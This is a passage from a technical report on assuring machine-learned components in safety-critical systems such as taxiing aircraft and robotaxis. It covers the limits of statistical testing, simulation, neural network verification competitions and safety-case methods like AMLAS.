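Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version of a program. When one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Networks that learn from similar data should have the same problem. For instance, the 50 smaller networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained all did badly on pixelated images.

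Components that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours would take about 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, it would take 1.14 million years. A camera network is near the difficult end of this range.

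Views differ on what this means in practice. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that the limits established by testing are not low enough for systems such as avionics, but questions whether the software has to be that reliable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

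Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that other researchers often credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only shown how much testing a given claim requires, and the amount that is practical varies between systems and over time. They also note that requirements have become harder to demonstrate. The requirement for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was at most one failure in ten million demands, and for a later British reactor design it was at most one in a billion.

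A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, three million times higher than the limit for catastrophic failures. In conventional assurance, developers fill this gap with evidence about design, showing that they specified, reviewed and traced the software with care. Littlewood and Strigini consider this evidence weak also. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure on the next project is one in twelve.

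Test results are still evidence, and a reviewer who has also read all four lines of the alarm's code has good reason to expect the alarm to work at distances nobody tested. The developers of a pedestrian detector have no complete specification and no code that explains its answers. Their tests are no weaker than anyone else's, but they have much less other evidence to add to them.

### Frames, weather and new versions

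The 3/n limit applies only if testers draw inputs in the proportions that the component will meet in service. A taxiing network that fails only on wet centrelines at dusk will fail more often at a rainier airport than its tests suggested. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about conventional programs, whose measured reliability can differ greatly between users. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

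Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore reject a single failure rate for most machine-learning components. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight of them. Each situation has its own estimate, along with a measure of how little anyone knows about it. With two possible outcomes, safe and unsafe, and the usual settings, that measure is

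uncertainty = 2 / (number of observations + 2).

A thousand observations on calm, dry days reduce the uncertainty for that situation to 0.2%, but leave it at 100% for windy, wet nights. When Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector trained on driving images, it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, and 3,000 failure-free trials in each would total about three million.

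Trials also have to be independent, and video frames are not. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the right answer for 99.9% of frames. At 30 frames a second, it gets about 108 of the 108,000 frames in an hour wrong. If those errors are scattered, the next frame corrects each one a thirtieth of a second later, before a car at 50 kilometres an hour has travelled half a metre. If all 108 come in a row, the car fails to detect a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds and travels 50 metres. The first detector may be adequate and the second could kill someone, even though their accuracy is the same.

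Clustering also weakens the statistics. If the detector made no mistakes for an hour, treating every frame as a trial would give an upper limit on the error rate of 3/108,000, or about 0.003%. But if the scene changes substantially only every ten seconds, the hour contains about 360 independent trials, and the limit is about 0.8%, roughly 300 times higher. Developers who report millions of test frames may have far less evidence than millions of independent trials would provide.

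Finally, the component in service must be the version that was tested. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes retraining as the usual response when a model performs badly in new conditions. Each retraining produces a new version that must be evaluated before it enters service. It is unclear how much of the old evidence applies to the new version, since even two networks trained on identical data can behave differently.

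### Shifted, rare and hostile inputs

Distribution shift can be hard to notice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for a standard classification task, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the fall to a slight statistical bias in how the new images had been chosen, leaving fewer than four points unexplained. The models therefore look better than the first result suggested. However, the test looks less reliable, because a difference that careful researchers had not noticed changed the score by several points.

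Larger models with broader training data tend to lose less accuracy when conditions change, as the larger networks did in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. This lowers the risk, but developers still do not know how much accuracy a model will lose under a change nobody has sampled. Developers can also try to detect a shift while the system is in service.

Rare cases are a problem even when the test inputs are perfectly representative. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A system with 10,000 such faults would still fail about twice a year, and repairing any one of them would leave that rate almost unchanged. Driving also involves many rare situations, each unlikely but together fairly common. The National Academies say that data on rare events are extremely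 challenging to gather, and that only simulation can provide data on events that have not happened yet.

Developers should search for rare cases deliberately, but the 3/n formula does not apply to the results. A test set in which one case in ten involves a child running out from behind a parked car is good for finding failures. To turn its results into a failure rate, developers have to know how often children run out in real traffic, which is usually as uncertain as the failure rate itself.

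A low measured failure rate is no evidence of safety against adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. Such a pattern of stickers would practically never appear by chance, so random testing is very unlikely to include it, but an attacker can put it on a road deliberately. The National Academies judged modern networks to be as fragile under deliberate attack as older methods of computer vision, "if not more so".

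### What millions of driverless miles show

The largest body of test evidence for any learning-enabled system that can kill comes from road vehicles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n formula, showing that driverless cars did no worse would require about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars about 400 years.

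Road testing on this scale was not feasible with a fleet of a hundred cars, but companies have since put much larger fleets into commercial service. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

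| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | – |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

If an 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 1,025 crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. With numbers this large, chance cannot explain the difference. The results have also been stable. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, which a journal accepted for publication, found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians.

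Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) marks Austin as an exception, so the overall figure apparently hides differences between cities. Analysts have pointed out another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

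Deaths remain harder to assess than injuries. Waymo's total is only now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, a figure that assumes no deaths. The total is also small by aviation's standards. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.5 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would support an upper limit of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, some 200 times higher than the one in a billion per hour allowed for a catastrophic failure in aviation. Robotaxis compare well because they are measured against human drivers, who crash far more often than airliners do.

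These data concern a whole system, which includes several kinds of sensor, maps, conventional software and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. They cannot show how often the camera network alone misses a pedestrian. Suppose it misses one in a hundred, and laser sensors detect 99% of the people it misses. The system then misses one person in 10,000. The rate would be the same if the camera network missed one in a thousand and the laser sensors detected 90% of those. A manufacturer that installed the first network without the laser sensors could expect a hundred times as many missed pedestrians, and could not have predicted this from the crash record.

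The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, and the newest version has driven only some of them. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless service in four more cities and had begun trials of a new vehicle with a specialist on board. Past results are good grounds for optimism about these changes, but they do not measure the effects. Waymo puts its driving system through a formal safety review before deploying it on public roads. The first such review had to rely on other evidence, because a record of 270 million driverless miles can only be collected after the cars are allowed to drive.

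### Simulated miles

Simulation removes the shortage of test miles. If 10,000 computers each simulate driving at a hundred times normal speed, they complete a million hours of driving every hour and reach three billion hours in about four months. Simulation also solves the oracle problem, because the simulator's data include the position of every pedestrian. Asaadi and colleagues obtained the true distances for their taxiing network from a simulator.

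Littlewood and Strigini recognised in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then about the equipment that runs and marks the tests, rather than the number of tests. Suppose a component completes three billion simulated hours without failure, but one real hour in 100,000 includes something the simulator does not reproduce, such as low sun on a wet windscreen. If the component fails in half of those hours, its real failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 5,000 times the limit that the simulation seemed to establish, and more simulated hours would not reveal the problem.

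This problem affects camera networks more than most conventional programs. The alarm receives a distance as a single number, and 6.0 metres is the same input whether it comes from a simulator or a runway. A network receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values and can respond to differences in texture or lighting that a person would not notice, so simulated images are themselves a distribution shift. A simulator that skips the images and gives the driving software a list of objects avoids this difficulty, but its tests leave out the network that has to find the objects.

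Simulated failures are better evidence about real driving than simulated successes. When a car hits a pedestrian in a simulator, engineers can stage the same situation on a test track with a dummy and find out whether the failure is real. They can also stage some of the situations that the car handled well, and if the results match, they have a reason to trust the simulator in similar situations. But engineers can only stage situations they have thought of, and the ones missing from the simulator are likely to be missing from the track tests as well.

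## Can mathematical proof close the gap?

A test, whether on a road or in a simulator, tries one input at a time. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, including ones nobody thought of testing. Neural network verification tries to prove statements of this form:

for every input *x* in a stated region, the network's output N(*x*) has a stated property.

The region might be all distances between 6 and 50 metres, and the property might be that the alarm sounds. Huang and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for methods that give a guarantee. The strongest guarantee is a definite answer, where the method either proves that the property holds throughout the region or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the property. When a method cannot give a definite answer, it may offer only bounds on the output or a statistical limit on the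 error in its claim.

### A proof by hand

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. It receives a number *x* between −1 and 1 and calculates

y = relu(x) + relu(−x),

where relu (short for rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero, as in the alarm's neurons. The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1. Trying values supports this, since 0.3 gives 0.3 and −0.8 gives 0.8, but no number of trials would prove it.

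The simplest method, interval arithmetic, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation ignores that the two outputs can never both be positive. Splitting the range of *x* at zero and treating each half separately fixes this.

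| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The last two rows cover every possible *x*, which proves that *y* is never more than 1. Researchers call the first step bound propagation and the second branching.

Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. If a neuron's total z lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then relu(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

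relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels *x* and gives a bound of exactly 1. Unlike the plain ranges, the straight lines preserve how both neurons depend on *x*.

For the three-neuron alarm, interval arithmetic alone proves the whole specification. At distances from −5 to 5 metres, the totals of the Left and Right neurons both lie between −10 and 0, so both neurons output zero and the alarm stays silent. Beyond 5 metres on either side, one total is positive and the alarm sounds. If the Left neuron had the faulty weight of −0.1, a verification tool could return −6 metres as a counterexample without anyone choosing that test.

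The cost comes from branching, because the number of cases can double with every neuron. For 300 neurons it can reach about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has a method that is always fast. They did this by building logic out of neurons. For instance, if *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

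1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any method that quickly verified every network could therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Most networks do not encode such puzzles, though. Reluplex, the algorithm in the paper, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

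### Collision avoidance

They tried the algorithm on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These 45 networks imitate a table that takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They could replace it and need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. That network scores five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

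Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough for the networks, because errors could lie between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and looked for inputs that violated them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
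| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | proved for all |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
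| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | proved |

The queries that Reluplex answered took about ten days of computing, almost half of it on property 1. General-purpose solvers would have done much worse. Katz and colleagues tried five of them on eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, and none solved more than three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

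The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the other aircraft is far away.

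Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could change around five arbitrary points before the advice changed. At one of these points, no change of up to 0.1 in any input altered the advice. Proving this took four hours, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. At another point, a change of 0.05 or less was enough to alter the advice.

Current tools handle the ten properties easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that includes them. The contest now applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools answered every query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 queries in under three seconds.

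ACAS Xu shows that engineers can specify and verify at least some properties of a learning-enabled component, but it is a favourable case. It has only five inputs, each a physical quantity, so an engineer can translate "directly ahead" into a range of distances and angles. The table also provides a known target, which helps engineers judge whether surprising advice is an error. Even so, the ten properties specify behaviour only in chosen regions, so proving them does not prove that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

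### The 2026 competition

In the competition's main track, 13 tools attempted 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branching, answered 94% of them. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
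| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

One kind of property for the aircraft part requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. For the sentences, the classification must stay the same throughout a region that contains rewordings of the same sentence. The queries about photographs and traffic signs test whether small changes to the pixels can alter the classification.

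In 2023, Durand and colleagues wrote that formal verifiers were slow, worked only on small networks and failed to scale to real aerospace models. Their claim about size is out of date, because the network for large photographs has dozens of times as many parameters as the one in the taxiing study. The kind of network and the size of the region now matter at least as much as the number of parameters. Some of the 18 queries about large photographs allow changes to only one pixel, while 77 queries about the transformers went unanswered, even though the transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The percentages also don't show how well verifiers would do in everyday work, because the designers of several tasks removed the queries that a simple method could solve.

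Memory is another obstacle for large networks. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a method that breaks the proof into smaller problems and refines the assumptions each one relies on. On 140 properties of seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. One entry in the competition uses networks trained to withstand changes to every pixel. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

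The tools contain errors. The organisers penalised one tool for 94 incorrect results and another for 58, and even the winner had one incorrect result. There may be more, because a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the inputs, searches for violations and reports a property as proved if it finds none. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they may be false. SobolBox still earned credit for 115 proofs on ACAS Xu and received no penalties there.

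A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries in the transformer task, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether those extra proofs are right. The task's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples and warned that the task might not expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check, and researchers have begun producing such proofs.

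### Changes in pixels and changes in the world

Most of the image queries concern local robustness, which means that changing any of the pixels by up to ε does not alter the network's answer. On the transformer task, ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Local robustness does not make the answer correct, because a network can be just as robust on images it misclassifies. The two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

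Few events on a road look like a small change to every pixel. If a pedestrian in a black coat stands against a white wall and the picture moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at the edge of the coat change from white to black. The new picture lies far outside the region, even if ε is a hundred steps of brightness. An ε large enough to include it would also include every other possible image, most of which show no pedestrian. The property would then be false for any useful detector. Durand and colleagues similarly argue that pixel noise can represent some sensor errors, but not changes in brightness, saturation or scale.

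It is better to define the region by what causes the image to change, such as camera movement. For one competition task, the designers used a detailed three-dimensional map of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel varies as a camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such queries and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that size, covering one metre of forward movement would take 50,000 proofs, which would apply to only one line of travel through one scene. The six counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because the region allows each pixel to vary separately and so includes images that no camera position would produce.

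Nobody has a comparable map of everything a car might meet.

### Rounding errors

Many verification methods are based on exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The correct total is 1, but in the common 32-bit format the sum of the first two numbers rounds back to 16,777,216, so the computer gets 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. An alarm that sounds whenever the total is above zero would depend on the order of addition, and a proof based on exact arithmetic would not account for this.

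Networks rarely contain such large numbers, but small rounding errors matter when an output is close to a limit. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated region and reran the network on a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

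A verification tool also rounds its own calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues said this increased their confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounded arithmetic.

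Of the obstacles to proof, rounding is the easiest to deal with. If engineers prove that an output stays within its limit by some margin, and show that rounding cannot shift the output by as much as that margin, then the output also stays within its limit on the aircraft's computer. They have to repeat the rounding analysis if they change the processor or the order of the calculations.

### From the network to the aircraft

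A proof about a component does not show that the whole system is safe. Suppose the taxiing network always outputs the exact distance from the centreline, and every second the steering moves the aircraft back by 2.5 times that distance. An aircraft that starts 2 metres to the right will be 3 metres to the left a second later, then 4.5 metres to the right, then 6.75 metres to the left, and the swings will keep growing until it leaves the runway.

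If the steering instead corrects half the reported distance, the system can tolerate an imperfect network. With *p* as the true position and *e* as the network's error, the position after one second is

p − (p + e)/2 = (p − e)/2.

If the aircraft is within 5 metres of the line and the error is at most 1 metre, the aircraft will be at most 3 metres from the line a second later. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the aircraft never goes beyond 5 metres. Engineers call this a closed-loop proof because it includes the effect of each output on the next input.

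Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice that ACAS Xu gives, but left to later work the proof that an aircraft following it avoids collisions. A separate competition now covers closed loops, and Sasaki (2026) contrasts its focus on the behaviour of whole systems with specifications of a network alone. Some VNN-COMP tasks also combine a controller, a model of how the machine moves and its safety limits into one network. The verification tool then checks whether any state inside a safe set leads to a state outside it. In one such task, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 queries and refuted the other six. The networks in that task receive the machine's state directly, as two to six numbers, so the proofs do not have to account for a camera.

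If the controller uses a camera, the proof also needs a rule for which images can appear at each position. Another VNN-COMP task uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The controller comes from a 2021 paper by Sydney Katz and others on verifying such controllers. A second trained network, called the generator, replaces the camera. It produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the generator and the controller form a network with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs.

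The queries apply an idea from a method for verifying whole control systems. It replaces the network with simple linear formulas, one for each small region, and a margin for error. The tool checks that the steering command always stays within the margin:

A·x + b + lower margin ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

Nine tools answered all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. Where the bounds hold, engineers can use the formulas in place of the network to calculate where the aircraft could go, much as in the example with half corrections. The queries only establish the bounds, so a closed-loop proof also needs the equations of the aircraft's motion.

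Such a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet centreline at dusk, the proof does not cover that case. The generator is itself machine-learned, and the evidence that its images match those from a real camera has to come from testing. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the generator is a domain assumption. Because the proof relies on this assumption, it is progress only if the generator is easier to check than the controller.

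A proof can also cover the ordinary code around a network, such as the program that counts detections in Pai's sign detector. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) presents a tool for verifying programs that mix learned and conventional parts. Alternatively, engineers can leave the network unverified and rely on a verified fallback controller to take over.

### When proofs become cheap

AI is making verification tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It answered 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for incorrect results. Anyone can check its counterexamples by running the network on them, but its proofs are harder to check because the competition does not yet require a record that can be checked separately.

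AI can also write proofs about ordinary programs. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports success rates of 27% in the proof language Lean, 44% in the programming language Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and predicts rapid improvement. The speaker argues that developers should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. They could instead have AI write conventional code with a proof that it meets its specification. That would work well for the alarm. But nobody can give the AI a complete specification of a pedestrian detector, and an easier proof of some other statement may be of little use.

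Zheng and colleagues suggest that large general-purpose models could also help with the missing statements by extracting requirements from documents, proposing formal versions and identifying missing assumptions. They want engineers to treat the results as drafts and check that each one is consistent, traces back to a system requirement and agrees with how the system behaves.

Fast proofs can help with this drafting. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 of ACAS Xu led to the conclusion that the property required something the system did not need. In 2017 such checks took days. The competition's time limits now allow six hours for all 186 queries, so engineers could try many candidate properties and revise them as counterexamples appear. However, somebody still has to decide whether each counterexample is a fault. The 2026 competition included 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are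 monotonic, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, and four tools refuted every one. Whether that is a problem depends on whether safe advice has to be monotonic, which only people who understand collision avoidance can judge.

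## What can be argued when correctness cannot be shown?

Tests and proofs do not show how an aircraft's vision neural network will respond to an image that nobody anticipated. Its developers can still argue that the aircraft is safe if they claim less about the network. For a learning-enabled component, developers claim that its errors are bounded, detected or harmless in a particular system under stated conditions, whereas in conventional assurance they claim that a component meets its specification.

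The taxiing aircraft that corrects half its reported distance every second illustrates all three. The closed-loop proof showed that errors of up to 1 metre keep it within 3 metres of the centreline. If a single estimate is wrong by 7 metres, the aircraft ends up at most (3 + 7)/2 = 5 metres from the line, and the next good estimate brings it back to within 3. An isolated error of up to 7 metres is therefore harmless, but two in a row are not, because the second could take the aircraft (5 + 7)/2 = 6 metres from the line. Something other than the network has to detect longer-lasting errors and stop the aircraft.

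This argument does not require a rule for every possible image. But it depends on the aircraft's steering and speed and the width of the runway, so it does not apply to the same network in another aircraft.

### A safety case for taxiing

Engineers present this reasoning in a safety case, or in an assurance case if the argument also covers qualities other than safety. They start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, the broad claim might be that it stays on the runway at one airport, in daylight and clear weather.

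| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft within 5 m of the line is on the runway | measurements of runway and aircraft | some taxiways are narrower |
| If errors stay within 1 m, the aircraft stays within 5 m | proof about the steering | tyres slip on a wet surface |
| Larger errors are rare, isolated and at most 7 m | tests on images kept out of training | successive images look alike, so errors may come in runs |
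| A monitor detects larger or longer-lasting errors | tests with deliberately bad estimates | the monitor may fail on the same images |
| The aircraft then stops in time | braking trials | detection may come too late |
| The aircraft taxis only in the stated conditions | operating rules, weather checks | fog may arrive halfway |

The third row is the weakest, because whatever causes the network to err in one image is probably still in view a second later. The argument then depends mostly on the monitor and the brakes.

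### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of argument into a general method with six stages. Each stage ends with a pattern of claims for developers to complete.

In the first stage, developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component is responsible for. In one of the guidance's examples, a component has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. In the second stage, developers translate each such requirement into ones they can measure on the model, such as detecting anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Developers divide the data into three sets and reserve one for verification. They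 train the model in the fourth stage and verify it in the fifth, by testing, formal proof or both.

The last stage deals with what happens when the model is wrong. Developers predict its errors, record them in a log and show that the rest of the system can tolerate them. For example, a detector may briefly lose a pedestrian who walks behind an obstacle. The system can ignore a gap of a few frames because it can assume the pedestrian is still there. Developers also have to monitor whether their assumptions hold. If a detector is only meant for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark.

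*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that developers must produce. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) still lists AMLAS among current methods, alongside newer ones such as the BIG Argument.

The hardest step to justify is deriving a number such as 0.93 from a hazard at a crossing. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what developers can specify. They also assume that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements, and leave others to support that claim. The patterns include a claim that the test platform represents the real one, but no guidance on how to show it. A developer could therefore complete every stage while still relying on a simulator that nobody has examined.

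### Objections to safety cases

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the traditional safety case relies on precise specifications, known ways of failing and a stable design. Developers of generative AI often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may have no correct answers to test against, so they compare the model with people or older systems that nobody certified. A supplier may also change the model without telling the company that uses it.

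Their reply is a set of reusable templates that distinguish kinds of claim, argument and evidence, with patterns for comparing a system with a baseline and for reassessing it after an update. The templates should make cases easier to review, but they cannot supply missing evidence. Showing that a new system is no worse than the present one gives little assurance if nobody knows how safe the present one is. The objections matter less for the taxiing network, which stays frozen and whose errors engineers can measure.

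Developers may also write safety cases to persuade, and so leave out their doubts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes writing objections, called defeaters, into the case, as in the last column of the table above. Its developers held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for such objections. Writing down a defeater makes a known problem harder to ignore, but doesn't help with problems nobody has thought of.

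Researchers have also tried to calculate a single level of confidence from the structure of an argument. Asaadi and colleagues criticise these calculations for relying on subjective inputs that are hard to validate. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field observations into one score, because these kinds of evidence differ in strength and rest on different assumptions. According to Herd and colleagues, companies give numbers for selected components and argue the rest in words.

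The most demanding recent attempt concerns a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, assume Level A, the grade for failures that could be catastrophic. They organise the argument around three properties:

- *Intent*: the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want.
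- *Correctness*: the implementation meets the requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the implementation that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the difficult property, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore require developers to identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and to deal with each either inside the component or in the equipment that receives its output. They accept that even a network working as well as anyone can expect will sometimes be wrong about an unfamiliar image.

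They also concede that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete. Their open questions include how to quantify a network's probability of failure, how to test whether data are representative and how to detect failures in service. A Level A argument needs answers to all of these, so they have outlined a case clearly, but most of the evidence is still to come.

### Predicting the network's errors

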